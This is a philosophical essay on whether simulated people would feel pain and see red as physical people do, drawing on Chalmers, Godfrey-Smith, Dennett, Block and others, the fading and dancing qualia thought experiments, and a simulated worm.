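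The fourth arrangement is the living brain in a tank again, but now it has a simulated arm for the ball to hit. Even a biological theorist can agree that the brain's pain is real, although the bruise is only simulated. It is uncertain whether the computer can send the brain the right signals.

### Hot showers and skateboard crashes

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks some experiences may be harder to simulate than people expect. His *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023) comments on *Reality+* (2022), in which Chalmers argues that we should take seriously the possibility that we are living in a simulation. In a footnote on how hard it would be to build a simulated world, Godfrey-Smith gives a hot shower and a skateboard crash as possible examples.

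In his 2024 reply, Chalmers took this remark to be about a biological brain wired up to a simulation. He suggested that the body might affect the brain in ways other than ordinary sensory input. The question is then whether the brain itself has to get warm and jolt around, or only has to represent warmth and motion. He suspected that advanced simulators could deal with this problem in several ways. He then set it aside, because in a full simulation the brain is simulated too, so the simulators would need only "a simulation of a warm brain in a hot shower".

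Godfrey-Smith, in *Simulation Scenarios*, a short response to Chalmers, confirms that he had wired-up brains in mind. He agrees that the body plays a special role in these experiences, but does not agree that it does so by some route other than the senses. A crash is hard to simulate because it involves many sensations, registered by receptors all over the body. There are jolts, scrapes and pains, a tangle of limbs, a moment upside down and the loss of some skin. He thinks that people who expect virtual reality to become indistinguishable from ordinary life rely too heavily on the example of vision. He adds another hard case, getting too close to a fire and breathing in the smoke. Still, he allows that simulators might manage all of it.

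By this standard, a ball hitting the forearm is fairly easy to simulate, though the blow would jar the elbow and shoulder too, and the woman might stumble. If the signals were crude, a living brain wired to the simulation would feel something different from a real blow, but that wouldn't show that a fully simulated woman feels nothing.

Godfrey-Smith has a separate objection to full simulations. He doubts that experiences like ours can occur in many non-biological systems, partly because he suspects that large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain matter to them. He argues that a computer wouldn't reproduce these oscillations just by writing values very quickly to a grid of memory addresses. It would have to contain a version of the process itself, with the right relations between its parts, and relations that can only be mapped onto those in a brain wouldn't be enough.

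Chalmers replies much as he did to Searle, but adds that the parts of a running computer can affect one another in real patterns of oscillation, and that at some level of abstraction the computer replicates the brain's dynamics. The two philosophers disagree about which level matters. When the woman's computed nociceptors fire, one value changes and causes others to change in the order that nerve signals would follow. The simulation has this order but only describes the movement of ions across a membrane, so whether she feels pain depends on which of the two matters for pain.

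Neither of them is certain. Chalmers treats the biological view as a serious possibility, and Godfrey-Smith gives a 10% probability to the view that simulated people with roughly human experiences are possible. Godfrey-Smith also applies the shower example to full simulations, but here his objection is the amount of computation required. Anyone who wanted to create billions of such people would have to compute all their showers, crashes and lungfuls of smoke in fine detail, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would do this.

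### Is the simulated bruise a real thing?

Chalmers also believes that the ball and the bruise are real, a position he calls virtual realism. *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers 2018) argues that virtual objects are digital objects, not fictional ones. According to Beisbart, one of Chalmers's main arguments is causal. Virtual objects seem to make things happen, both in the virtual world and in the minds of its users. But a digital object, consisting of processes in a computer, is what actually makes them happen, so the virtual object must be the digital object. If that is right, the ball is a digital object in the computer, and it really did make the woman's computed nociceptors fire.

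Chalmers has another argument about people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation. In *Précis of Reality+*, he says that photons are whatever plays the role that photons play in physics. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are digital entities. The same reasoning could apply to bruises. If so, a bruise in the woman's world is the digital entity that follows a blow, discolours the skin, hurts when she presses it and fades within a couple of weeks.

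This can be compatible with Chalmers's test for what a simulation reproduces, because the word "bruise" may refer to different things in different worlds. A bruise in our sense would fail the test for the same reason as a storm, since it needs actual blood. But Chalmers compares a simulated Earth to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, where the liquid that people call "water" has a different chemical composition from ours. When they say "water", they mean their liquid. Similarly, the simulated woman can truthfully say that she has a bruise, even though nothing in the computer is a bruise in our sense.

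Fictionalists think this is too generous. McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, reject both a weak and a strong version of Chalmers's realism. They prefer an account based on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fictions are games of make-believe with props. In Walton's example, children play a game in which tree stumps count as bears. If there are thirty stumps in the wood, then there are thirty bears in the game, though no bears exist. For a simulated accident, the props would be the images on a screen, or perhaps the processes in the hardware, and in the game a ball hits an arm.

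Beisbart begins his case against Chalmers with Tina, a ten-year-old who asks for a cat for Christmas. Her parents give her a headset in which she can see a cat and make it purr. On Chalmers's view, she has received a real virtual cat. Tina points out that, if so, her father, who helps scientists run simulations, deals with real virtual galaxies and markets every day. Beisbart agrees that the two cases must be treated alike, and he finds it implausible that so many simulated things exist.

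His argument is stronger when it is unclear whether a computer is simulating anything. A standard way to estimate the area of an irregular shape is to have a computer pick points at random and count how many land inside it. Someone could describe this as throwing pebbles at the shape, though people usually don't. If the computer does contain digital pebbles, we can create objects just by describing calculations differently. If it doesn't, whether a digital object exists depends on how somebody understands the program, which would be strange for a real object.

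Beisbart also questions whether anything in the hardware can be identified as the cat. A typical computer has a few processors that handle everything in turn, and none of them is dedicated to the cat. A data structure in the programmer's sense is an abstract way of organising data, so it can't cause anything. This objection seems less serious, because a photograph on a disk still exists and can be deleted even if it is stored in scattered pieces that the machine moves around. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers answers Beisbart and other critics by saying more about what data structures and digital objects are.

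Even if digital objects exist, they may have far fewer properties than the things they are named after. Beisbart gives the example of a simulated table that the program treats only as a rigid body, so there is no fact about whether it is wooden or plastic. Likewise, if the programmers model the bruise as a patch of skin that gets darker, it contains no blood, not even digital blood. A simulation that follows every cell would give the woman a much more detailed bruise.

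None of this settles whether the blow hurts. Beisbart notes in a footnote that we know mental states exist, while the existence of virtual objects is in dispute. If the simulated woman is in pain, she knows it, whether or not people outside the simulation consider her arm real.

But one of his arguments might also count against her being in pain. He says that the link between the hardware and the cat depends on conventions, because people interpret certain physical processes as calculations about a cat. If her computed neurons depend on conventions in the same way, her brain is as fictional as the ball, and she feels no more pain than a character in a novel does. This resembles Lerchner's mapmaker argument, and a functionalist can again reply that the causal pattern doesn't need an interpreter. A fictionalist whose only complaint is that simulated objects would add too many things to the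 world can deny that the ball exists without taking a position on her pain.

### Dennett's pain program

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Daniel Dennett (1978) explores what it would take to put pain into a computer by imagining a program written to satisfy a sceptic. In the first version, someone types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto a person's left foot, and the computer prints that the person is hopping about on the right foot and screaming. The sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour, so Dennett adds nerve fibres, memory and attention to the output. When the sceptic says that the pain is still missing, Dennett adds a sentence saying that there is a pain in the left foot, and then a description of how it feels, from dull pressure to "shimmering hot flashes".

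The computer feels no pain when it prints this. The program is a theory about people in pain and was never meant to feel pain itself. So Dennett turns it into the control system of a robot. When somebody drops a token representing an anvil into a slot representing a toe, the robot trembles, whimpers and says where the pain is. A light marked "dull throb" comes on whenever a person would feel one. The sceptic still isn't satisfied, because the label on the light doesn't make the robot feel a throb.

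The simulated woman is not quite like the printed report or the robot. In a footnote, Dennett discusses a similar case, Terry Winograd's 1972 language program, which could move blocks around and answer questions about them, though the blocks existed only inside the computer. Dennett doesn't think there is a clear-cut distinction between the program putting a cube on the table and describing that action. He credits the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum with the observation that the same output can be interpreted as behaviour or as a description of somebody else's behaviour, and the woman's flinch can be read either way.

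She differs from the anvil program in an important way, because the anvil program's programmer has to put in a theory of when people are in pain and what they do about it. The programmer of a brain simulation needs a theory of neurons instead, and the code doesn't have to mention pain.

Dennett next draws a flow chart of pain, based on the physiology of the time. Signals from the injury pass through a "gate" in the spinal cord, which other signals can partly close. This may be why rubbing a sore arm helps. After the gate, the pain signals take two routes. An older, lower path in the brain seems to determine how much the pain bothers someone, while a newer path to the cortex helps to locate the pain and identify its type. Other boxes in the chart represent belief, desire, attention and speech.

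The chart has no box for the pain itself. Dennett considers adding one between the analysis of the signals and the person's reactions, but he can't find anything for it to do. If it only passes the signals on, the chart already includes that step. If it is supposed to contain the real hurting, it isn't clear what to put inside. He suggests two little men, one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light goes on, but then the pain would belong to the man being beaten and not to the person.

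He argues that nobody can build a computer that feels pain because our ordinary ideas about pain contradict one another. Many people believe that anyone who thinks they are in pain really is in pain, and that pain is essentially awful. It follows that anyone who thinks they are in pain must be going through something awful. Yet patients who have taken morphine often report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it, and patients who have had a lobotomy say much the same. Denying that these patients really believe they are in pain would imply that people can't say what they believe.

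If no theory can make all our intuitions about pain true, there is no true theory to build a robot from. As Dennett admits, the same argument would prove that humans never feel pain, which he calls outrageous. He recommends giving up the idea that pain has any essential features. Pain would then be whatever state brain scientists find to be causing its normal effects, if they find one. Once they had a good theory of this state, engineers could in principle build a robot that had it. Dennett says "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot" even before everyone got used to the idea.

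Dennett is therefore much more open to the possibility of machine pain than his title suggests. His argument also affects what it would mean for the simulated woman to have the same pain as a physical one. Suppose she takes simulated morphine and says that her arm hurts as much as before but no longer bothers her. It would be unfair to conclude from this that she isn't in pain, since a physical patient might say the same thing. She should be compared with a physical person who has taken the same dose.

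A biological theorist will be less impressed. Dennett calls it highly implausible that a machine with a human being's functional structure might lack pain because it had the wrong biochemistry. Godfrey-Smith holds a view close to the one Dennett rejects. He quotes a later passage, from 2001, in which Dennett himself describes recent neuroscience as a series of triumphs for "the lovers of detail", because the geometry of the connections, the location of chemicals and the timing of nerve impulses had all turned out to matter. These findings make a convincing flow chart of pain much harder to draw, though they don't show that the details have to be biological.

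### A worm in a simulated body

The published simulations that join a detailed nervous system to a body are of animals much smaller than people. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which simulates the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, an animal about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. BAAIWorm models 136 of these neurons with realistic shapes and connections, and links them to a soft three-dimensional body with muscles, which moves through a simulated fluid. The neurons drive the muscles, and the body's movement changes the signals that reach the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards something that attracts it, much as a real worm does.

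BAAIWorm has several elements in common with the accident in the park. Simulated forces act on a simulated body, sensory signals reach a simulated nervous system, and its activity moves the body. But the simulation doesn't include torn tissue, the firing of damage receptors, or a mark left afterwards. A real worm couldn't bruise either, because it has no blood vessels, though it does recoil from a harsh touch.

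The simulation leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, so it isn't a complete copy of the worm's program. Strong AI implies that a complete copy would feel whatever the worm feels, but nobody knows whether a worm feels anything. A simulated human would at least be a copy of something we know can feel pain.

### Simulated torture

In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how people react to torture. The agency creates simulated people with fully functioning simulated brains and subjects them to simulated torture. He thinks this is horrific if they are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they aren't conscious.

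It makes little difference here whether the victims' injuries are digital objects or fictions. The agency could leave out the injuries and send pain signals straight to the simulated brains. This would be just as cruel if the victims felt the pain. If nobody felt anything, even perfectly detailed simulated wounds would be no worse for the victims than wounds in a film are for its characters.

Chalmers defends the moral importance of consciousness with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill one conscious human being. You can switch it to another track, where it will kill five zombies, which in philosophy are near-duplicates of people with no experience. Most people Chalmers has polled said they would switch. They are less sure when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, and Chalmers says his own intuition wavers. So some people may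 think that intelligent behaviour has some moral value even without experience.

Chalmers thinks that other kinds of experience matter morally besides suffering. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being's interests count only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Against this, Chalmers gives the example of a "Vulcan" who sees, thinks and has goals but never feels pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. On his view, a simulated Vulcan would therefore matter morally, but a ball on the arm wouldn't hurt it, and the agency couldn't make it suffer. For someone who can suffer, Singer and Chalmers would both count the pain itself as a reason not to inflict it.

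Chalmers believes that a full simulation of a human would be conscious in much the same way as the original, so he concludes that simulated people matter as much as anyone else. The agency might reply that its prisoners are only computer processes. Chalmers asks how we would feel about that reply if we turned out to be simulated ourselves and the people running the simulation wanted to kill five of us to save one of their own.

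The agency's plan could be wrong even if its prisoners probably feel nothing. Someone at the agency who shared Godfrey-Smith's doubts would still be accepting up to a one-in-ten risk of torturing people who could feel it.

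## A red ball seen in a physical and in a simulated world

Even if simulated people have experiences, red might look different to them. Imagine that Paula is physical, her twin Simone is simulated, and each has a red ball in front of her. Paula's ball reflects mostly long-wavelength light, which acts on the cone cells in her eyes. For Simone's ball, the computer stores how much light it reflects at each wavelength and uses these numbers to calculate how her simulated cones respond. From then on, her brain's program goes through the same states as Paula's. Both twins say the ball is red and can pick it out of a bowl of limes.

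Internalists about qualia think the felt quality of an experience depends only on what goes on inside the perceiver. Externalists think it also depends on what the perceiver's inner states are connected to. Paula's inner states are connected to the surface of a rubber ball, and Simone's to numbers in a computer's memory.

### What goes on inside the twins

Internalists often treat their view as obvious. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz describes a brain that, by accident, spends its whole life in a vat. Its states don't have the function of tracking anything outside it, yet it might have a rich stream of experience.

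Adam Pautz has also offered a less intuitive argument from colour science. Blue looks more like purple than like green. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), blue surfaces reflect light more like green surfaces than like purple ones. The similarities we experience match our brain activity better than they match the surfaces, which suggests that the brain determines how colours look. An externalist can reply that vision represents the surfaces correctly but misleads us about how similar they are.

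Internalism alone doesn't show that the twins have the same qualia. Philosophers usually define it as the claim that perfect physical duplicates have the same qualia. Simone shares Paula's program but not her neurons, so she isn't a physical duplicate. The twins have the same qualia if qualia depend only on the program. An internalist who thinks that brain chemistry also matters could say that the ball looks different to Simone, even though her surroundings don't affect her qualia.

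### What the twins' experiences track

Externalism about qualia usually starts from a puzzle about where colours are. A flashbulb goes off and Bertie sees a green after-image, but nothing in the room or in his brain is green. Representationalists answer that his visual system is representing a green blob in the room that isn't there. The green he is aware of is a property that his experience attributes to the blob. Likewise, the red that Paula is aware of is the redness that her experience attributes to the ball.

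Representationalists often add that experience is "transparent". If Paula tries to concentrate on her experience instead of the ball, she finds only the ball's colour and shape. Brian Loar describes this argument in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, but thinks it isn't enough to rule out qualia.

Pautz uses the term "tracking relation" for whatever connection to the environment makes a brain state represent red and not some other property. Michael Tye's view is roughly that the state represents red because, in good conditions, it occurs when red things are present. Fred Dretske's is that the state represents red because it has the function of indicating red things. Both conclude that two people with identical brains could have different colour experiences if their brains tracked different properties. William Lycan, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, agrees. His main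 argument is that if colour qualities are what experiences represent, and every plausible theory of representation involves the environment, then the qualities depend on the environment too. He admits that this isn't a very strong argument, since his opponents reject the first premise.

Simone's brain tracks a digital property, so on this view the ball might look different to her. That depends on what redness is. If redness is a particular way of reflecting light, nothing in Simone's world has it. But redness might be a more abstract property that anything has if it plays the right role among lights, surfaces and eyes. Both balls would then be red, and an externalist could say that they look the same. Externalism therefore allows the twins' experiences to differ but doesn't guarantee that they do, and it doesn't describe what the difference would be like.

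The twins' histories also matter. If someone made Simone this morning by scanning Paula, Simone's brain states might still have the function of indicating reflected light. An externalist might then expect Simone to start with the same experience of red as Paula and lose it after living among digital objects for long enough.

### Inverted Earth

In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) uses a gradual change of this kind to argue against externalists. Inverted Earth is a planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. The lenses cancel the colour swap, so you notice nothing unusual.

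When you first arrive on Inverted Earth, you mistakenly think its yellow sky is blue. But Ned Block argues that if you arrived at the age of 15, 50 years later your word "blue" would mean yellow, as it does for everyone around you, and your visual states would represent yellow too. Yet the sky would look the same to you as it always had. If so, what your experience represents has changed but its felt quality hasn't, so they can't be the same thing.

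Dretske, Tye and Lycan reply that the felt quality changes too, but you don't notice. Block objects that you can remember how the sky looked on each birthday back to your childhood. They answer that the contents of your memories have changed as well, so you now mistakenly seem to remember a sky that looked yellow.

It is also hard to imagine the change happening. If the look of the sky drifted from blue to yellow, it ought to pass through green, and nobody thinks it would. Lycan points out that we also have no good account of how a belief about blue turns into a belief about yellow. But a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another for a while, and it is much harder to make sense of a sky that looks partly blue and partly yellow in this way. Bartlett's *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* argues that the case is a bigger problem for Tye's and Lycan's theory than even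 its critics suppose.

If someone wired Paula's living brain into Simone's world, the externalist would have to say much the same about her. Over the years, red would come to look different to her, and she would never find out. This is hard to believe but not contradictory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* sets out three claims behind the dispute that can't all be true:

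1. What an experience represents depends partly on the perceiver's environment.
2. The qualia of an experience consist in what it represents.
3. Qualia depend only on what is inside the perceiver.

David Chalmers rejects the first claim, Block the second, and Dretske the third. Anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough to determine a person's experience has to side with Block or Chalmers, because on Dretske's view, two runs of the same program can produce different experiences in different surroundings.

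### Putnam's brain in a vat

The best-known argument about minds and their surroundings, which Hilary Putnam made in 1981, concerns words. Putnam asked whether a brain that had always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying its signals, could be right in thinking "I am a brain in a vat". He argued that it couldn't, because a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection to it. The brain has never had that connection to real vats, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the simulation. It isn't inside one of those, so its thought is false. A brain put in a vat last week could be right, because its word "vat" got its meaning from real vats.

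By the same reasoning, Simone and Paula mean different things by "red ball". Both would sincerely use the same words to describe what they see, and neither could discover the difference by examining her own thoughts.

Putnam's argument doesn't show that the two people's experiences differ too. In his example, he holds fixed how everything seems to the brain and asks what its words refer to. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, likewise describes a brain in a vat with experiences indistinguishable from his own, though he thinks its beliefs are about a computational world. Similarly, the people of Twin Earth mean a different liquid by "water", but it doesn't follow that their liquid tastes different from ours. To infer a difference in qualia from a difference in reference, we would need to assume that qualia consist in what an experience refers to, which is the externalist claim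 in dispute.

### Colour and space in a simulation

The philosopher Terence Horgan agrees that a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as an ordinary person, but he thinks they would be misleading. In his view, experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties such as roundness, and the things around a brain in a vat don't have the spatial properties they appear to have. If this also applies to Simone, she has the experience of a round ball, but nothing in her world is round.

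Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that experience presents the world at two levels. At one level, it presents the ball as having a simple, primitive Redness, spread over its surface exactly as it appears, and as sitting in an absolute Space that contains everything. Chalmers capitalizes these words and calls the properties "Edenic" because objects would have had them in the Garden of Eden. At the other level, "red" and "round" pick out whatever properties play certain causal roles.

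Physics suggests that our world doesn't contain Edenic properties. Apples are red even though they lack Edenic Redness, and Michael Jordan is over six feet tall even though relativity seems to rule out absolute Space. Simone's world also lacks Redness and Space, but it has digital properties that play the roles of colour and distance. Chalmers concludes that her world is no worse than ours in this respect.

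Horgan accepts something similar for colour, since he thinks our colour experiences are always mistaken while our judgements about colour are often true. But he thinks space is the way it appears. Chalmers answers that space appears to be Euclidean, non-relative and fundamental, whereas physicists describe it as non-Euclidean, relative and perhaps not fundamental. He allows that experience might not commit us to Euclidean or fundamental space, so his case rests mainly on relativity. Horgan also thinks digital properties aren't eligible to count as space. Chalmers says the reasons for this restriction are unclear.

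Christopher Peacocke challenges the idea that anything that plays the right role could count as space. He imagines a flat world of sounds in which sounds affect one another only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, but it still seems to be pitch, not space. Chalmers replies that the case looks different if pitch also causes experiences of location. He thinks that if we learned our own world was like this, we would say that one dimension of space had turned out to consist of pitch. Simone could say something similar if she learned that the distance between her and the ball was a relation between stored numbers.

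Chalmers's distinction lets internalists say what the twins' experiences have in common. Each experience presents an Edenically Red ball, and each also picks out the property that plays the role of red. The experiences differ only in which property that is. If what they share determines felt quality, the ball looks the same to both twins. Dretske could accept the distinction and still insist that the property itself determines felt quality. Chalmers's exchange with Horgan can't settle this, because both assume that a brain in a vat has the same experiences as an ordinary person.

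### The inverted spectrum

In 1689 John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and neither would ever know that their ideas differed. Modern versions use a circle of hues with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. Let $I(h)$ be the hue opposite $h$. When a person called Invert sees something of hue $h$, she has the experience other people have when they see $I(h)$.

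The swap stays hidden only if any two colours $a$ and $b$ are exactly as similar as $I(a)$ and $I(b)$. Human colour vision doesn't seem symmetrical enough for this. People can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so Invert would confuse some shades that everybody else can tell apart. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Some philosophers therefore discuss simpler cases, such as people who see only in black, white and grey. Others doubt that any possible range of colours is perfectly symmetrical.

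Even a hidden colour swap would refute only behaviourism, since a functionalist could attribute the difference in experience to different inner workings. Simone has the same inner organisation as Paula, so her colours could be inverted relative to Paula's only if qualia can differ while the organisation stays the same. Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that this idea is coherent and therefore a serious problem for functionalism. But a coherent idea can still describe something impossible. Nobody could rule out gold with an atomic number other than 79 just by thinking, yet nothing with a different atomic number could be gold.

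A programmer couldn't produce this stronger inversion just by editing codes. If the codes for red and green were swapped only in the signals from Simone's eyes, she would notice and report that grass now looked red. Swapping them everywhere, including in her memory and speech, would change only the labels and leave every causal relation as it was. If her colours are inverted relative to Paula's, the cause must be something the program doesn't specify, such as the hardware. Chalmers tries to rule this out with his "dancing qualia" argument, in which he imagines switching a person between neurons and silicon.

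Physical people probably already differ slightly in how they experience colour. In a 1968 experiment, Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find a green with no trace of blue or yellow. The choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, wide enough that a light that looks pure green to one person can look distinctly bluish or yellowish to another. So a slight difference between Simone's red and Paula's wouldn't by itself make Simone's unlike a human being's.

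### A different texture

In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014), Eray Özkural argues that the difference could be much greater. He compares a human brain with a digital copy of it. He thinks the copy would probably have experience, because the simplest theory is that every physical system has some. But he also thinks experience is physical, and the copy consists of different physical processes. Their experiences would therefore have the same logical structure but a different "texture", much as a 35 mm film and a digital transfer of it contain the same scenes in different media.

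Part of his evidence comes from drugs. Psychedelics and anaesthetics change the brain's chemistry, and experience changes with it. As Özkural notes, the chemistry might be part of the experience, or the drugs might only be changing the brain's computation. The evidence fits both explanations, so it doesn't show that a simulation with the right computation would produce a different experience.

He also argues more generally that a significant physical change must bring some mental change, since otherwise mental states wouldn't be identical to physical states. This doesn't follow. Every game of chess is a physical event, but players can replace a wooden set with a plastic one without changing the game. A functionalist can likewise hold that each of Simone's experiences is a physical event in the computer and the same kind of experience as Paula's.

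Özkural also suggests measuring the difference between A and B by how much information their complete physical descriptions share. This measure would count every difference between neurons and chips, whether or not it affected experience. He says that a computer's power supply isn't part of its computation, so we would first have to decide which physical details belong to the experience. Nobody knows how to do that.

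He presents his conclusion as likely but not certain. If experience consists in the brain's electromagnetic field, for example, he thinks artificial neurons that accurately reproduced every electrical signal might in principle reproduce the experience perfectly. If experience depends on quantum effects, a quantum computer might come much closer to the original experience than an ordinary computer.

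### Why "I can't tell the difference" isn't enough

Özkural predicts that if we scanned Paula and asked her copy whether red still looks the same, the copy would say that nothing had changed. He thinks this would prove very little, because the copy has to remember the old experience to compare it with the new one. She remembers it by running a process on her new hardware, so the memory has the new texture too, and she has no memory of how red used to feel.

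The answer is uninformative for another reason. If the copy runs Paula's program correctly, the program determines what she says. Let $R$ be her report that red looks the same. If the experience is the same, she will make the report, and if it is different, she will make it anyway:

$$P(R \mid \text{same}) = P(R \mid \text{different}) = 1$$

By Bayes' theorem, hearing the report shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the probability that the experience is the same. A report that red looked different would mainly be evidence that the copying had gone wrong.

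Even without a change of hardware, being unable to tell two experiences apart doesn't make them the same. Suppose a long row of paint samples runs from red to orange, and nobody can distinguish any sample from the next. If each sample looked the same as the next, the first would look the same as the last. But the first and last look different, so at least two neighboring samples must look different even though nobody can tell them apart.

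Some philosophers think this takes hidden differences too seriously. Daniel Dennett doubts that anything is wrong with a person who has fully adapted to inverted colours and notices no problem. Others hold that comparing one person's qualia with another's makes no sense. But if they are right, the question of whether red looks the same to Simone and Paula has no answer, so we can't conclude that it does look the same.

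Paula can't compare her experiences directly with her neighbour's either. Locke thought that different people's ideas were usually very much alike and said he could offer many reasons, but he didn't give them. One reason later philosophers have given is that people have similar brains and bodies. Paula can apply this reason to her neighbour but not to Simone, who resembles her only in organisation.

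## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The main argument that organisation alone determines experience starts with an ordinary person and changes only what their brain is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues by *reductio*. He assumes that a silicon copy of a brain would feel nothing, or something different from the original, and derives consequences that he thinks nobody should accept.

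He grants that one can describe an unconscious copy without contradiction. He claims only that, under the laws of nature in our world, experience is an organisational invariant, so a copy that keeps the brain's causal organisation keeps its experiences.

### Fading qualia

A man with a throbbing headache is watching a basketball game whose players wear bright red and yellow. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip pick up the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron. The chip computes how the neuron would have responded and sends that response to the neighbouring neurons. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can exchange digital signals without any chemistry between them. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, contribute to the processing,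 the surgeon replaces them too.

Chalmers calls the patient Joe when he is about halfway through and Robot when every neuron has gone. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the patient talks and acts the same way throughout. If silicon can't support experience, and experience fades gradually, the stages might look like this:

| Neurons replaced | What he says about the uniforms | What he experiences |
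|---|---|---|
| None | They are bright red and yellow | Bright red and yellow |
| One | The same | Almost exactly the same |
| About half (Joe) | The same | Perhaps a weak pink and a muddy brown |
| All (Robot) | The same | Nothing |

Instead of fading, experience might vanish all at once when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron. The surgeon could then turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. No known fundamental law has a jump like this, and any place for the jump would be arbitrary. The surgeon could also work in smaller steps, so that the change depended on a few molecules.

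The remaining possibility is that Joe's experience fades. If so, he raves about the colours when he sees only a weak pink. He complains about the noise, which to him is a distant rumble, and about a headache that is barely a twinge. He is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, although he is conscious, rational and paying attention. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, such people can judge their own experiences reasonably well. Someone falling asleep also loses experience gradually, but doesn't insist that they are wide awake. Some blind patients do insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably hasn't faded, and that Robot is therefore conscious too.

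Searle described the operation differently in 1992. In his version, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. This patient knows what he is experiencing but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for the panic to be. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if the man were enjoying the game, and Searle surely doesn't attribute the panic to the chips.

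### Dancing qualia

Even if this argument works, Robot might see blue where the original man saw red. The patients in between could see intermediate hues, and none of them would be badly wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. So Chalmers needs another argument to show that Robot and the man have the same experiences.

Suppose that Robot does see blue, and that the patient's brain is replaced in ten equal steps. Ten differences too small to notice can't add up to the difference between red and blue. So the experiences at two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although only a tenth of the brain differs between them.

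The surgeon now takes a patient at the earlier of these two stages and installs the silicon circuit from the later one as a backup, with a switch. In one position, the switch connects the living circuit to the rest of the brain, and an apple on the desk looks red. In the other, it connects the silicon circuit instead, and the apple looks blue, or at least clearly different. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the colours "dance". But the rest of the brain receives the same signals from both circuits, so the patient can stare at the apple throughout without noticing any change.

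Chalmers thinks this is even harder to accept than Joe's condition, because the change is large and sudden and happens while the patient is looking for it. He adds that the molecules in our brains change constantly, so if qualia depended on such details, our colours might be dancing now. A biological theorist could reply that qualia depend on the living cell, which survives when its molecules are replaced but not when a chip replaces it.

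Chalmers sees no point in doing the experiment, since he knows he would report a constant red, though he says the report would make him even more confident. It shouldn't add to his confidence, because, like Paula's copy, he would say the same thing either way. The argument depends entirely on the principle that attentive people notice large changes in their experience.

If both arguments succeed, fading qualia shows that a silicon copy has experiences about as rich as the original's, and dancing qualia shows that the experiences are the same, apart from differences too slight to notice. Chalmers originally considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, but he has since changed his mind, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). So by Chalmers's own estimate, the case that the copy has experiences is stronger than the case that they match the original's.

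Neither argument works against an externalist such as Dretske. The switch doesn't change the apple or the desk, and Chalmers admits that it can't vary the patient's history. Dretske could accept that the apple looks the same with either circuit and still think that a ball made of stored numbers looks different to Simone.

### From a silicon brain to a simulated person

Robot is still very different from a simulated person. Its roughly hundred billion chips are separate objects that act physically on one another, and they sit in a living body at a real basketball game. In a simulation, the brain, the body and the game are all stored as numbers in a program. Each neuron is a set of these numbers, which the computer's processors read and update in turn.

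Removing the body is easier to defend than putting the brain into a program, because a computer could send the chips the signals that the body would have sent, as it does for the brain in the tank. Putting the brain into a program also requires the premise, discussed in the storm example, that the computer actually has the brain's causal organisation and not just a description of it.

Chalmers argues for this by having the surgeon replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips. Each person watches for incoming signals and sends out whatever the neuron would have sent. If they don't fit, normal-sized people can do the same job by radio from outside the skull. Ned Block devised a very similar case in the 1970s as an objection to functionalism. He imagined the population of China organised to do together what a brain does, linked by radio to one another and to an artificial body. He thought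 it bizarre to suppose that this would create another mind with its own experiences. If it wouldn't, this is a case of absent qualia.

Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that 10<sup>11</sup> neurons should produce experience, yet they do. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show that the population is conscious, because we each know from our own case that neurons can produce experience and nobody knows this about populations. So Chalmers relies on the fading argument again. If a network of people has no experience, then a brain that is half neurons and half people should have faded experience and be unable to notice.

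He then lets the workers "double up". Each takes on another neuron's job and keeps written records of both neurons' states. (A real Chinese population would have to do this from the start, since 1.4 billion people simulating 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would have to handle about 70 each.) Eventually a single worker does everything, updating the records one by one. This is the Chinese room with a slip of paper for every neuron, and a processor works through a computer's memory in roughly the same way.

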